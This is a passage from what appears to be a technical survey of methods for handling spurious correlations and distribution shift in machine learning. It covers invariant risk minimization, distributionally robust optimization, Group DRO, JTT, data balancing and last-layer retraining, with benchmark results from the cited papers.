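This is a bilevel problem, meaning that each constraint contains a minimization of its own, which makes it very hard to solve for a neural network. Comparing the best classifiers of different environments directly also works badly. If the representation contains X₂ multiplied by a tiny number c, the best classifier compensates by multiplying it by 1/c, so the measured disagreement grows as the representation approaches the right one. The practical version, IRMv1, avoids both difficulties:

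minimize over Φ: Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w · Φ) at w = 1‖² ]

Here Φ outputs the prediction itself, and w is a dummy multiplier fixed at 1. The first term is the ordinary loss. The gradient in the second term measures whether scaling all the predictions in an environment slightly up or down would reduce the loss there. If it would, the predictor is not optimal for that environment, and the second term adds a penalty weighted by λ.

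A short calculation shows how this works for the three variables. With squared error, the gradient is 2E[Φ(Φ − Y)], where E denotes the average. For a predictor Φ = aX₁ + bX₂,

E[Φ(Φ − Y)] = s²[(a + b)(a + b − 1) + b(b − 1)] + b²

This is a straight line as a function of s², so it can be zero at two different values of s² only if it is zero everywhere, including at s² = 0, where it equals b². So b must be 0, which leaves a(a − 1) = 0. The only predictors with zero penalty are therefore X₁ and the predictor that always outputs zero, and the ordinary loss rules out the second. With one environment, many combinations of a and b would have zero penalty.

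### Colored MNIST

To test IRM on a neural network, Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST, which has much the same design as the tinted low and high digits of Pezeshki and colleagues. The researchers flipped 25 percent of the labels at random, which limits what shape alone can achieve, and colored each digit red or green. The color matched the label in 80 percent of images in one training environment, 90 percent in the other and 10 percent in the test environment. The table gives accuracy over ten runs:

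| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Standard training on gray images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without color | 75% | 75% |

IRM's accuracy came within about six points of that of a network trained on grayscale images. IRM was told which environment each image came from, but not which feature was spurious. It could use the difference between the two training environments, since color matched the label 80 percent of the time in one and 90 percent in the other. Standard training pools the images and so loses this difference.

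This case favors the method because there is one spurious feature, its reliability differs between the environments, and nothing else changes. Arjovsky and colleagues note that a method enforcing equal predictions for each label could in principle do as well, because the labels and shapes have the same distribution in every environment. Pezeshki and colleagues used a penalty on large outputs, tuned on reversed-color images, and did about as well on their version without using environments.

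Training can also be difficult. One developer's reproduction, *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, reached more than 60 percent accuracy on the test environment after much tuning, but the results varied with the random seed. When the penalty was too heavy, the network became the zero predictor from the calculation above, giving every image the same output and staying at 50 percent accuracy.

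### The argument for IRM

The case for expecting IRM to work in a new environment rests on these premises:

1. There are enough training environments to expose every predictor that uses spurious features.
2. The environments change how spurious features relate to the label, but not how core features do.
3. A predictor with almost no practical penalty satisfies the ideal constraint.

If all of them hold, a predictor with low loss and almost no penalty uses only relationships that will persist.

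### How many environments are enough

Rosenfeld and colleagues tested the argument on a mathematical model in which every example has some core features and d spurious ones. For a given label, the core features follow the same normal distribution in every environment, while the averages of the spurious features vary between environments. They prove that when the input is a linear mixture of these features, IRM generally finds the right predictor if there are more than d environments. With d or fewer, its best solution generally uses spurious features.

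Invariant risk minimization (IRM) can fail to exclude spurious features when they compensate for one another. Suppose two spurious features have the same amount of noise, and for positive examples they average 2 and 1 in environment A, and 1 and 2 in environment B. For negative examples, the signs are reversed. Each feature alone needs a different weight in each environment, which violates IRM's constraint that the same classifier be optimal in both. But their sum averages 3 in both environments and predicts the label equally well in both, so IRM will use it to lower the loss. If the averages for positive examples in a new environment are −2 and −1, the sum indicates the wrong label. A third training environment with averages of 0.5 and 0.5 would have ruled out the sum, which would average 1 there and need a different weight.

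Photographs may have hundreds of spurious features, but few datasets include data from hundreds of hospitals. Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove that, with too few environments, a predictor that uses only spurious features can satisfy the invariance constraint and have a lower error than the correct predictor, if those features are informative enough.

Arjovsky and colleagues had already acknowledged that their theorem needs a number of environments that grows with the size of the representation. They called this pessimistic, since two environments were often enough in their experiments. In simulations with ten causal inputs, ten effects of the label and three environments, IRM recovered the causal coefficients more accurately than standard training or invariant causal prediction. This result counts against the claim that IRM always needs so many environments. When all the differences between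 environments come from a single number such as s², each environment can rule out many wrong predictors. But engineers seldom know whether their data have such a simple structure.

### Which differences between environments help

Splitting one dataset at random can produce any number of environments, but they all have the same distribution. If color matched the label in 90 percent of images in both halves of Colored MNIST, IRM would have no basis for rejecting color. The differences have to come from how people collected the data, and ordinary practice often removes them. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the makers of MNIST shuffled digits by different writers to give the training and test sets similar mixes, and that this discarded information about what stays the same across writers. Splitting the data by a recorded variable creates differences, but it can also introduce new spurious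 correlations or destroy the stable relationship.

Sometimes there is no stable relationship to find. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, study tasks in which the best answer for the same input changes between environments, as when groups of readers disagree about whether a sentence is offensive. Suppose 90 percent of one group and 20 percent of another, equally large, call a sentence offensive. A model that doesn't know a reader's group does best to predict "offensive", which is wrong 45 percent of the time, while knowing the group can reduce this to 15 percent. Zhu and colleagues prove that models without such information are suboptimal on these tasks, so predictions should take the environment into account. On the usual image benchmarks, however, one classifier can work well in every environment, which they suggest is one reason standard training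 is hard to beat there.

### What the practical penalty enforces

The ideal constraint concerns every prediction separately. Among the examples that receive a given score, the label should have the same average in every environment. IRMv1 checks only whether scaling all the scores together would help, so errors at different scores can cancel out. Suppose a model gives half the examples a score of 0.4 and the other half 0.8, and we record how often each group turns out positive:

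| Score | Positive in environment A | Positive in environment B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 60% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 70% | 90% |

The scores mean different things in environments A and B. But with squared error, the gradient is proportional to 0.4(0.4 − 0.6) + 0.8(0.8 − 0.7) = 0 in A and 0.4(0.4 − 0.2) + 0.8(0.8 − 0.9) = 0 in B, so the penalty is zero.

Arjovsky and colleagues knew of this gap and left open whether the loss term would always reject such predictors. It does not always do so, and *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows that the practical version can miss natural invariances even in very simple problems modeled on IRM's own motivating examples, and can then do worse than standard training in new environments. It adds that IRM may choose a suboptimal predictor even when it captures the right invariance, because the loss differs between environments.

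For nonlinear networks, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only core features on inputs close to those typical of each training environment, and switches to the standard, shortcut-using solution on all other inputs. With 100 spurious features, the predictor can make this switch on fewer than one training example in 250,000, so the penalty is tiny. In an environment far enough from the training ones, it uses the standard solution on almost every input. If the spurious correlations also reverse strongly enough, it is wrong more than 90% of the time.

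This proves that a low penalty doesn't guarantee the right behavior in new environments, but not that gradient descent would find such a contrived function. The simplicity bias described earlier gives some reason to doubt that it would. Rosenfeld and colleagues reply that the bad predictor can have a lower training loss than the right one, so the objective may favor it.

### Repairs

Several later methods keep IRM's loss term and replace its penalty. *Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2025) describes two of them. Risk extrapolation (REx) penalizes differences in average loss between environments. The other method penalizes differences between a model's confidence and its actual accuracy in each environment. This addresses the problem with the scores of 0.4 and 0.8, because a score means the same thing in every environment if the model is well calibrated in all of them.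 The theoretical objections also apply to REx, since Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their results to it and to similar methods.

Other repairs add a condition to invariance. *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* (2026) describes earlier work in which, under certain assumptions, limiting the information in the representation helps in classification tasks where invariance alone is not enough. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022) enforces independence conditions derived from an assumed causal graph, to separate causes of the label from its effects. The paper reports higher accuracy in the worst environment than all the methods it compared, and similar average accuracy. This approach uses knowledge of the causal direction, which IRM tries to do without, so its success depends on whether the assumed graph is right.

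### Causal features in real tables

If the difficulty is finding the causal features, an expert could choose them. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tried this on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. The data were tables with readable columns, and each task had a natural distribution shift. They classified the columns using published research and advice from a medical practitioner. For predicting diabetes, education and former smoking counted as causal. Obesity and diet counted as "arguably causal", because a diagnosis also changes how people eat and what they weigh. Hypertension and heart disease counted as anticausal, because diabetes raises the risk of both.

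Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models. In all 16 tasks, models that used every column were the most accurate, up to the margin of error, in both the familiar environments and the new one. In seven tasks, models that used only strictly causal columns did little more than predict the most common label. The strictly causal models also did not lose less accuracy in the new environment than models that used every column, and in seven tasks they lost significantly more. In the five tasks with anticausal columns, adding them to the causal columns improved accuracy in the new environment.

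IRM, REx and three related methods did no better than standard models trained on the arguably causal columns in any of the eight tasks where Nastl and Hardt could test them. Invariant causal prediction identified a cause in only one of six tasks. To check whether they had misclassified any columns, Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random sets of columns per task. Some sets clearly beat the full table in only one task, which was about students' answers, and all of these sets left out the skill that the question tested, which is plainly a cause.

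The obvious objection is that the tables omit many causes. For predicting deaths in hospital, only five of 7,491 columns counted as causal, and the theory guarantees robustness only for a model that includes all the direct causes. Nastl and Hardt accept that their results do not contradict the theory and conclude that its assumptions rarely hold in such data. They add that causal relations can vary from place to place. Smaller classes improved teaching in Tennessee, for example, but much less in California. Their results are strong evidence against dropping columns from an ordinary table because they are not causes. The evidence is weaker for images, where spurious and core features are often easier to tell apart.

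They also name tasks where causal methods might be useful. One is predicting pneumonia deaths among patients treated outside the hospital, where the asthma pattern would have misled doctors.

### When invariance is worth its cost

The three-variable example shows why discarding an effect of the label often does not pay. Take the predictor fitted to both inputs when s² is 4, which is 0.2X₁ + 0.8X₂, and compare its mean squared error with that of X₁ alone:

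| Environment | X₁ alone | 0.2X₁ + 0.8X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Training: s² = 4, noise variance of X₂ = 1 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Mild shift: s² = 1, noise variance of X₂ = 1 | 1 | 0.68 |
| Strong shift: s² = 1, noise variance of X₂ = 9 | 1 | 5.8 |

After the mild shift, the coefficients are no longer the best, but X₂ still carries enough information to be worth using. The invariant predictor performs better only after the strong shift. Nastl and Hardt found the same pattern in their simulations.

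Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, reach a similar conclusion and ask what changes when engineers have a few labeled examples from the new environment. In their illustration, doctors want to predict skin cancer in patients with a different range of skin tones. One symptom looks different in the new patients, and another may or may not. A model that uses only causes of the disease is safe, but one that also uses the second symptom will be more accurate if that symptom has not changed. Doctors can use labeled cases from the new population to find out whether it has.

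For linear regression, Kostin and colleagues prove that the number of new cases needed is roughly proportional to

log(number of candidate models) / Δ

where Δ is the smallest difference in error between the best candidate and any other. Large shifts tend to make Δ large, so a few cases may be enough to choose. When the candidates' errors are too close for the available cases, no method can reliably benefit from the causal knowledge, even if one of the candidates is exactly right.

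## Training for the worst distribution or the worst group

Instead of searching for invariant features, designers can state which shifts matter and train the model to do well under the worst of them. This approach is called distributionally robust optimization (DRO). Let 𝒬 be a set of distributions that the model might meet in use. DRO solves

minimize over θ: max over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[ℓ(f_θ(x), y)]

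where E_Q is the average over examples drawn from Q. If 𝒬 contains only the training distribution, this is the goal of standard training. Otherwise, the result depends on what the designers put in the set.

### Choosing the set

We can compare the common sets by imagining an opponent who sees the trained model and then picks the distribution in 𝒬 on which the model's loss is highest.

| Set | What the opponent may do | What the choice assumes |
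|---|---|---|
| Divergence ball | Reweight individual examples, within an overall limit | New data contain the same kinds of example in other proportions |
| Hardest fraction | Keep only the share α of examples with the highest loss | Every group that matters makes up at least a share α of the data |
| Wasserstein ball | Move examples a limited distance | New examples lie close to old ones, by the chosen measure of distance |
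| Mixtures of groups | Change the proportions of named groups | Somebody can name the groups, and the examples within each group stay the same |

For a divergence ball, let r be an example's new weight divided by its old one. The opponent may choose any weights for which the average of f(r) is at most δ, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Setting f(r) = r log r gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.

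A model trained against one set of distributions may not do as well against another. *Fast Distributionally Robust Learning with Variance Reduced Min-Max Optimization* (2021) compares standard logistic regression with two robust versions, one trained on a divergence ball and the other on a Wasserstein ball. Both robust versions had lower worst-case loss than standard training under either kind of shift, but the Wasserstein version did much better than the divergence version when an adversary could move examples a long way.

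A very broad set causes a different problem, because the model is trained for distributions that will never occur. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, therefore limit the set to mixtures of groups, which designers can define using the shortcuts they already suspect. An average of the groups' losses cannot exceed the largest of them, so training for the worst mixture is the same as training for the worst group.

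### Waterbirds and its four groups

To test this idea, Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds, the source of the landbird and waterbird pictures on which Lee and colleagues tested DivDis. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto scenes of forest, ocean or lake. In training, 95 percent of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background. The bird and the background together define four groups, with these numbers of training images:

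| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

In the validation and test sets, each kind of bird is split evenly between the two backgrounds, so the rare groups have enough images to measure accuracy. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four groups' accuracies.

This measure can reverse a choice between two models. Suppose the bird matches the background in 950 images and doesn't match in another 50. One model uses only the background, while the other uses only the bird and is right 90 percent of the time on any background.

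| Accuracy | Background rule | Object rule |
|---|---|---|
| 950 typical images | 100% | 90% |
| 50 atypical images | 0% | 90% |
| All images | 95% | 90% |
| Worst group | 0% | 90% |
| Hardest 20 percent of images | 75% | 50% |

The background rule has higher average accuracy, but the object rule has higher worst-group accuracy. The background rule also does better in the last row, even though that row describes a worst case, because the 200 hardest images for each rule include all of its errors, and the background rule makes 50 errors while the object rule makes 100.

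### Why free reweighting changes so little

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, prove that the same thing happens with divergence balls in general. When we count errors, each image has a loss of either 0 or 1. An opponent who can reweight images individually shifts weight from correct answers to errors, so the worst-case error depends only on how many errors there are. The rule with fewer errors on the training distribution therefore also has the lower worst-case error, unless both rules' worst-case errors are 100 percent, in which case they tie.

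Networks train on a smooth loss such as cross-entropy, not on error counts, but this only partly avoids the problem. Hu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a fully flexible model, divergence-ball training can still return exactly the classifier that is best for the training distribution. With limited data, it can return different parameters. For two-class problems, however, any solution it reaches is also a possible solution of standard training with a steeper loss. That loss penalizes large errors more heavily, which makes the model more sensitive to outliers but doesn't direct it toward the object rule. This also limits what we can conclude from the logistic regression experiment, which measured the smooth loss.

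Hu and colleagues restrict the opponent to reweighting whole groups, so raising the weight of a group's errors also raises the weight of its correct answers. They tested linear models on eight datasets, treating each class as a group and measuring error under the worst allowed change in class proportions. On the Adult dataset, this error was 30.4 percent with both standard training and individual reweighting, and 19.1 percent with group reweighting. The ordinary error rose from 15.3 to 18.7 percent. Group reweighting lowered the worst-case error on seven of the eight datasets.

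### Group DRO step by step

Sagawa and colleagues apply the idea to neural networks with a method called Group DRO. It requires a group label for every training example, though not for the examples the model meets in use. The method keeps a weight q_g for each group, and the weights add up to 1. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a group g at random, then draw an example from it.
2. Calculate the loss ℓ on the example and multiply q_g by e^(η·ℓ), where η controls how quickly the weights change.
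3. Divide all the weights by their sum.
4. Take a gradient step on the example, with its size multiplied by q_g.

Suppose four groups start with weights of 0.25 and η is 0.1. If an example from the waterbirds-on-land group has a loss of 2, that group's weight becomes 0.25 × e^0.2, or about 0.305. Dividing each weight by the sum of all four gives 0.29 for this group and 0.24 for each of the others. If the method drew ten examples from every group, with losses staying at 2 in this group and 0.1 in the others, this group's weight would reach about 0.69. As the model improves on this group, the group's loss falls and the other groups regain influence.

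An earlier algorithm by Oren and colleagues picked the group with the worst average loss at each step, but Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Sagawa's group proves that its gradual version approaches the best possible worst-group loss when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys). Neural networks do not meet this condition, so the evidence that the method works on them is experimental.

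A simpler alternative gives each group a fixed weight inversely proportional to its size. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 88.0 percent, compared with 91.4 for Group DRO. On MultiNLI, where the groups combine the label with the presence of a negation word, fixed weights reached 64.8 percent, compared with 66.4 for standard training and 77.7 for Group DRO. Group DRO differs in giving more weight to groups on which the model is doing badly, whatever their size. Sagawa and colleagues also construct a non-convex example in which no fixed weights lead to the best worst-group solution.

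### Why large networks need strong regularization

Group DRO did not work nearly as well when Sagawa and colleagues first trained networks in the usual way. A large network can memorize its rare training examples, so the training loss comes close to zero in every group, leaving almost nothing for Group DRO to improve.

The remedy is regularization, which here means keeping the network from fitting its training data perfectly. One form adds λ‖θ‖², a penalty on large parameters, to the loss. Another, early stopping, ends training after a few passes through the data. The table gives worst-group test accuracy, with standard training first and Group DRO second:

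| Regularization | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 60.0% / 76.9% | 41.1% / 41.1% | 65.7% / 66.4% |
| Strong penalty | 21.3% / 84.6% | 37.8% / 86.7% | no improvement |
| Early stopping | 6.7% / 86.0% | 25.0% / 88.3% | 66.0% / 77.7% |

The CelebA task is to recognize blond hair, and the rarest group is blond men, with 1,387 of 162,770 training pictures. In the first row, every model classified at least 99 percent of its worst training group correctly. Under these conditions, Group DRO did 17 points better than standard training on Waterbirds, only slightly better on MultiNLI and no better on CelebA, although Sagawa and colleagues say that it did no better than standard training.

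On the two image datasets, regularization lowered the worst-group accuracy of standard training. A regularized network cannot fit every training example, and its average loss is lowest when its errors fall in the smallest group. Group DRO prevents this by raising that group's weight.

Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and testing. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, the drop was 15.4 points in the smallest group and 1.0 in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add a term to each group's loss that shrinks with its size n_g:

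minimize over θ: max over g of [average loss in group g + C/√n_g]

With C = 2, the extra term is about 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Adding the term raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6 to 90.5 percent and lowered average accuracy from 96.6 to 93.7 percent.

The groups do not have to be exactly right. One CelebA experiment replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, which made 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9 percent, compared with 86.7 percent with the correct groups and 37.8 percent with standard training. Grouping by a related attribute can therefore be enough to improve worst-group accuracy, but someone still has to suspect the shortcut to choose that attribute.

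### Using a model's mistakes in place of group labels

Labeling the group of every training example is expensive. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method (JTT) that instead uses a model's mistakes to find atypical examples. JTT trains a standard model briefly, then trains a second model on data that repeat the training examples the first model got wrong several times over. Networks tend to learn the shortcut first, so the first model's mistakes are mostly on examples where the shortcut fails.

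On Waterbirds, the collected set contained 87.5 percent of the waterbirds on land. This group made up 19.1 percent of the set but only 1.2 percent of the training data. The specific images within each group mattered little, since replacing each one with a random image from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 points. Removing the waterbirds on water from the set lowered it by 6 points. These are typical images of the rarer class, so part of the benefit came from giving more weight to waterbirds in general.

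Learning from Failure, an earlier method by Nam and colleagues, trains two networks side by side. The first uses a loss that favors examples it already finds easy, which pushes it toward the shortcut. The second gives each example the weight

(first network's loss) / (first network's loss + second network's loss)

If the first network's loss is 3 and the second's is 1, the weight is 0.75. If the first network's loss is 0.1 instead, the weight is 0.09.

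Training on the hardest fraction of examples also needs no group labels, but it helped much less than JTT. The set of hardest examples changes as the model learns. On Waterbirds, the set sometimes included as few as 20 percent of the waterbirds on land. JTT also got worse when Liu and colleagues recalculated its set of mistakes every 10 or 20 passes through the data.

On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 72.6 percent with standard training, 86.7 percent with JTT and 91.4 percent with Group DRO. On CelebA, it was 47.2 percent with standard training, 81.1 percent with JTT and 88.9 percent with Group DRO. JTT's average accuracy across four datasets was 4.2 points below the best method's.

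### Throwing away most of the data

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, asked whether such methods are necessary. They compared them with four simple ways to balance a dataset. Subsampling discards examples until all groups, or all classes, are the same size. Reweighting keeps every example but draws from the small groups or classes more often. For each method and dataset, the researchers tried 50 combinations of settings and ran each one five times. These are the average worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, a collection of online comments that a model has to classify as toxic or not:

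| Method | Group labels in training | Average worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | no | 73.5% |
| JTT | no | 74.1% |
| Subsample classes | no | 69.6% |
| Reweight classes | no | 76.2% |
| Reweight groups | yes | 78.4% |
| Subsample groups | yes | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | yes | 80.5% |

On Waterbirds, subsampling groups leaves 56 images in each group, or 224 of the original 4,795. This method still had the highest score on that dataset, 89.1 percent, although the difference from Group DRO was within the margin of error.

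In these experiments, standard training reached a worst-group accuracy of 79.7 percent on CelebA, and JTT reached 75.6 percent, with a standard deviation of 7.7. Liu and colleagues had reported 47.2 percent for standard training. Both teams tuned their models by worst-group accuracy, so the wider search for good settings probably explains much of the difference. A large part of JTT's apparent advantage may therefore have come from a poorly tuned baseline.

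Group DRO still clearly outperformed the best balancing method on MultiNLI, by 78.0 percent to 69.6. Only about 7 percent of the training pairs have a negation word in the hypothesis, so a model cannot rely on that cue alone. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too drastic for such a mild shortcut. Subsampling groups would leave about 9,100 of the 206,175 pairs.

Reweighting and subsampling behave differently when training continues for a long time. In the two-feature example, gradient descent approached the maximum-margin direction, which depends only on the examples nearest the boundary. Deleting examples can change this direction, but giving them different positive weights does not. Networks behaved similarly. When Idrissi and colleagues considered only models with weak regularization, average worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for reweighted groups and 10.3 for Group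 DRO, but only 1.5 for subsampled groups.

*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that subsampling can lower worst-group error for maximum-margin classifiers when the data are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are fairly common. A larger group tends to contain more extreme examples, which can determine the decision boundary, and discarding part of the group makes this less likely. Adding correctly labeled data from the common groups can therefore increase error on the rare ones.

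### Group labels for choosing the model

All the scores in that comparison depend on group labels in the validation set, which the researchers used to choose settings and decide when to stop training. When Idrissi and colleagues used average validation accuracy instead, average worst-group accuracy fell by between 10.4 and 24.4 points, depending on the method. Group DRO fell from 80.5 to 65.6 percent, although it still had group labels for training. Standard training with group labels only in the validation set scored 73.5 percent. If engineers can label only one set, these results favor labeling the validation set.

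Liu and colleagues found the same dependence in methods that use no group labels in training:

| Worst-group accuracy | Hardest fraction | Learning from Failure | JTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, tuned by worst group | 75.9% | 78.0% | 86.7% |
| Waterbirds, tuned by average | 62.0% | 44.1% | 62.5% |
| CelebA, tuned by worst group | 64.4% | 77.2% | 81.1% |
| CelebA, tuned by average | 36.1% | 24.4% | 40.6% |

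When tuned by average accuracy, JTT did about as well as the ordinary networks of Sagawa and colleagues, which scored 60.0 and 41.1 percent. The validation set can be small, however. On Waterbirds, JTT still reached 86.9 percent with 119 labeled validation images, but only 76.0 percent with half as many.

These benchmarks probably make the choice easier than it is in practice. A validation set drawn at random from the Waterbirds training data would contain very few waterbirds on land, and Sagawa and colleagues warn that this would make tuning harder and noisier.

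*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical data, training more than 10,000 models. The algorithms improved subgroup accuracy only under some kinds of shift. Higher worst-group accuracy also came with worse results on other important measures, so ranking algorithms by worst-group accuracy alone can be misleading.

They also found a partial substitute for group labels. Choosing the model with the highest accuracy on its worst class worked surprisingly well and requires only the ordinary labels. But the validation set has to contain enough atypical examples. Suppose the 1,000 images in the simplified bird example are split evenly between the classes, and 5 percent of each class is atypical. The background rule then scores 95 percent on both classes and is chosen again. On the balanced validation set of Waterbirds, it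 would score only 50 percent on each.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent methods mostly refine the same steps. In *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) first train a model to estimate its uncertainty about each example, then adjust its classifier using weights that depend on its errors and uncertainty. They report significant gains in group robustness for images and text without group annotations. Their second stage also balances the classes, which Idrissi and colleagues found helpful on its own, so class balancing may account for some of the gain.

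Fazla and Hashemi select a small training set instead. Their first network concentrates on easy examples and so learns the shortcut, while a second learns what the first misses. On Waterbirds, the two networks' losses separately measure how hard the background and the bird are in each image. They report that standard training on a selected tenth of the dataset raised worst-group accuracy by 11.33 points. Idrissi and colleagues' result with 224 images makes this gain plausible, although only their subset required group labels.

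*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines inferred groups with the penalty from invariant risk minimization. During training, it measures how much more closely each image resembles the average of its own class than that of the other class. It then splits the images at the median of this measure and treats the halves as two environments. On Waterbirds, the two environments can differ only modestly, because only about 240 training images are atypical. Even if all of them fell in one half, they would make up 10 percent of it.

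Afterwards, ProME refits the last layer of several saved versions of the network on validation data with group labels and keeps the best one. It averaged 87.0 percent worst-group accuracy, compared with 83.9 percent for the best competitor with the same access to labels. The competitors' scores came from earlier publications that used their own training procedures. Since tuning alone can change a baseline's score by tens of points, ProME's three-point lead is weak evidence that it is better.

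### Text sources and human preferences

In language modeling, the groups can be sources of text, such as news, code and product reviews. Oren and colleagues applied Group DRO to language modeling in 2019. Sagawa and colleagues point out that a generative model cannot bring its loss to zero on every source, so trade-offs between groups arise naturally. The memorization that made Group DRO ineffective in image classifiers should therefore be less of a problem in language models.

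Raw loss is a poor guide to which source needs more training, because some text is harder to predict than other text. Suppose a model has a loss of 3.1 on chat messages, where the best possible loss is 3.0, and a loss of 2.0 on code, where the best possible loss is 1.0. Worst-group training would concentrate on the chat messages, although the model has far more to learn about code. Subtracting an estimate of the best possible loss from each source's loss would direct training to the code, but the result would depend on that estimate.

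Human preference data can be grouped in a similar way. For reward models that favor long answers, the two groups could be comparisons where people preferred the longer answer and comparisons where they preferred the shorter one. Training for the worse group would penalize reliance on length. But if raters often disagree about comparisons in the second group, its loss will stay high whatever the model learns, and Group DRO will keep raising its weight. The gains on Waterbirds and CelebA do not show how Group DRO would handle such disagreement, because a bird's species and background are rarely in doubt.

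## Whether networks learn the intended features anyway

Group DRO adjusts every layer of a network, but the problem may be only in the last one. In most classifiers, many layers turn the input into a representation, and an output layer then computes a weighted sum of the representation's features. When a network misclassifies a waterbird on land as a landbird, its representation may lack the bird's features, or it may capture them well while the output layer gives more weight to the background.

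Suppose the representation has one feature for the bird and one for the background, each +1 for water and −1 for land. With output weights of 1 and 3, a waterbird on land scores 1 − 3 = −2, so the network classifies it as a landbird. Changing the weights to 2 and 0 would correct this without changing the representation.

An experimenter can find out which layers cause the errors by keeping the representation fixed and fitting a new output layer on images in which the background does not predict the bird. If the new layer does well on the rare groups, the representation already contained the bird's features. Otherwise, the features are either missing or in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract.

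### Replacing the output layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, turned this test into a repair called deep feature reweighting:

1. Train the network normally, without group labels.
2. Discard the output layer and freeze all the others.
3. From held-out examples with group labels, keep the whole smallest group and draw equally many examples from each of the other groups.
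4. Run the frozen network on these examples and record their representations.
5. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the representation, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero.
6. Repeat the last three steps with different random draws, ten times in all, and use the average weights as the new output layer.

They then measured worst-group accuracy on the test set:

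| Dataset | Worst group, standard training | Worst group, new output layer | Worst group, Group DRO | Average, standard training | Average, new output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

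The new output layer did about as well as Group DRO on three of the four datasets, although Group DRO needs group labels for the whole training set. The averages weight each group by its share of the training data, so they fall when the model stops using a feature that helps on the training distribution.

Removing the background at test time gave similar evidence without any refitting. A network trained on the usual bird pictures had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8 percent on ordinary test pictures and 93.7 percent when the birds appeared on plain gray. Another network, trained only on birds with matching backgrounds, scored 38.4 and 94 percent on the same two tests. But both networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, which includes many birds, so they may have learned the relevant features before being trained on this task.

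Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, partly answer this objection. Their six datasets included satellite photographs and chest X-rays, which look so unlike ImageNet pictures that a network has to learn much of what it needs from the new data. They fitted new output layers both to ordinary networks and to networks trained with robust methods. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was originally 68.8 percent with standard training and 90.6 percent with Group DRO. With new output layers, it was 91.1 and 90.0 percent. No robust method kept an advantage of more than one or two points on any of the six datasets. Most of the benefit of Group DRO therefore seems to come from better output weights.

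The choice of pretraining affected the representation more. With standard training and a new output layer, ConvNeXt, a newer pretrained network, reached 97 percent on Waterbirds and 92 percent on CelebA. On the satellite photographs, which show 62 types of land use, its accuracy was still only 50 percent in the region where it did worst.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski had earlier shown the limits of invariant risk minimization. In *Domain-Adjusted Regression* (2022), they suggest that standard training may already learn sufficient features for new environments too, and that the difficulty lies in fitting a robust linear predictor to those features. Their method adjusts the features from each environment to a common form before fitting one predictor, and it did at least as well as earlier methods.

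### The stacked images again

The stacked images of Shah and colleagues are a harder test, because the digit matches the label on every training example and the network can ignore the photograph. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the experiment with cars and trucks in the lower half, and with easier pictures of sevens and nines or coats and dresses. When the upper digit always matched the label in training, every version scored 0 percent on its worst group of mismatched images. With a new output layer, the networks still reached high accuracy on the lower digits and the clothes. They did so on the cars and trucks only when the upper digit was sometimes wrong in training, but one mismatch in a hundred images was enough.

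Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, returned to the cars and trucks with no exceptions. He trained small four-layer networks in successive rounds. After each round, he found the three input directions that each layer except the output layer responded to most strongly, and prevented later networks from using them. The first networks relied only on the digit, as in the original experiment. In later rounds, replacing the photograph with one from the other class caused errors more than 70 percent of the time.

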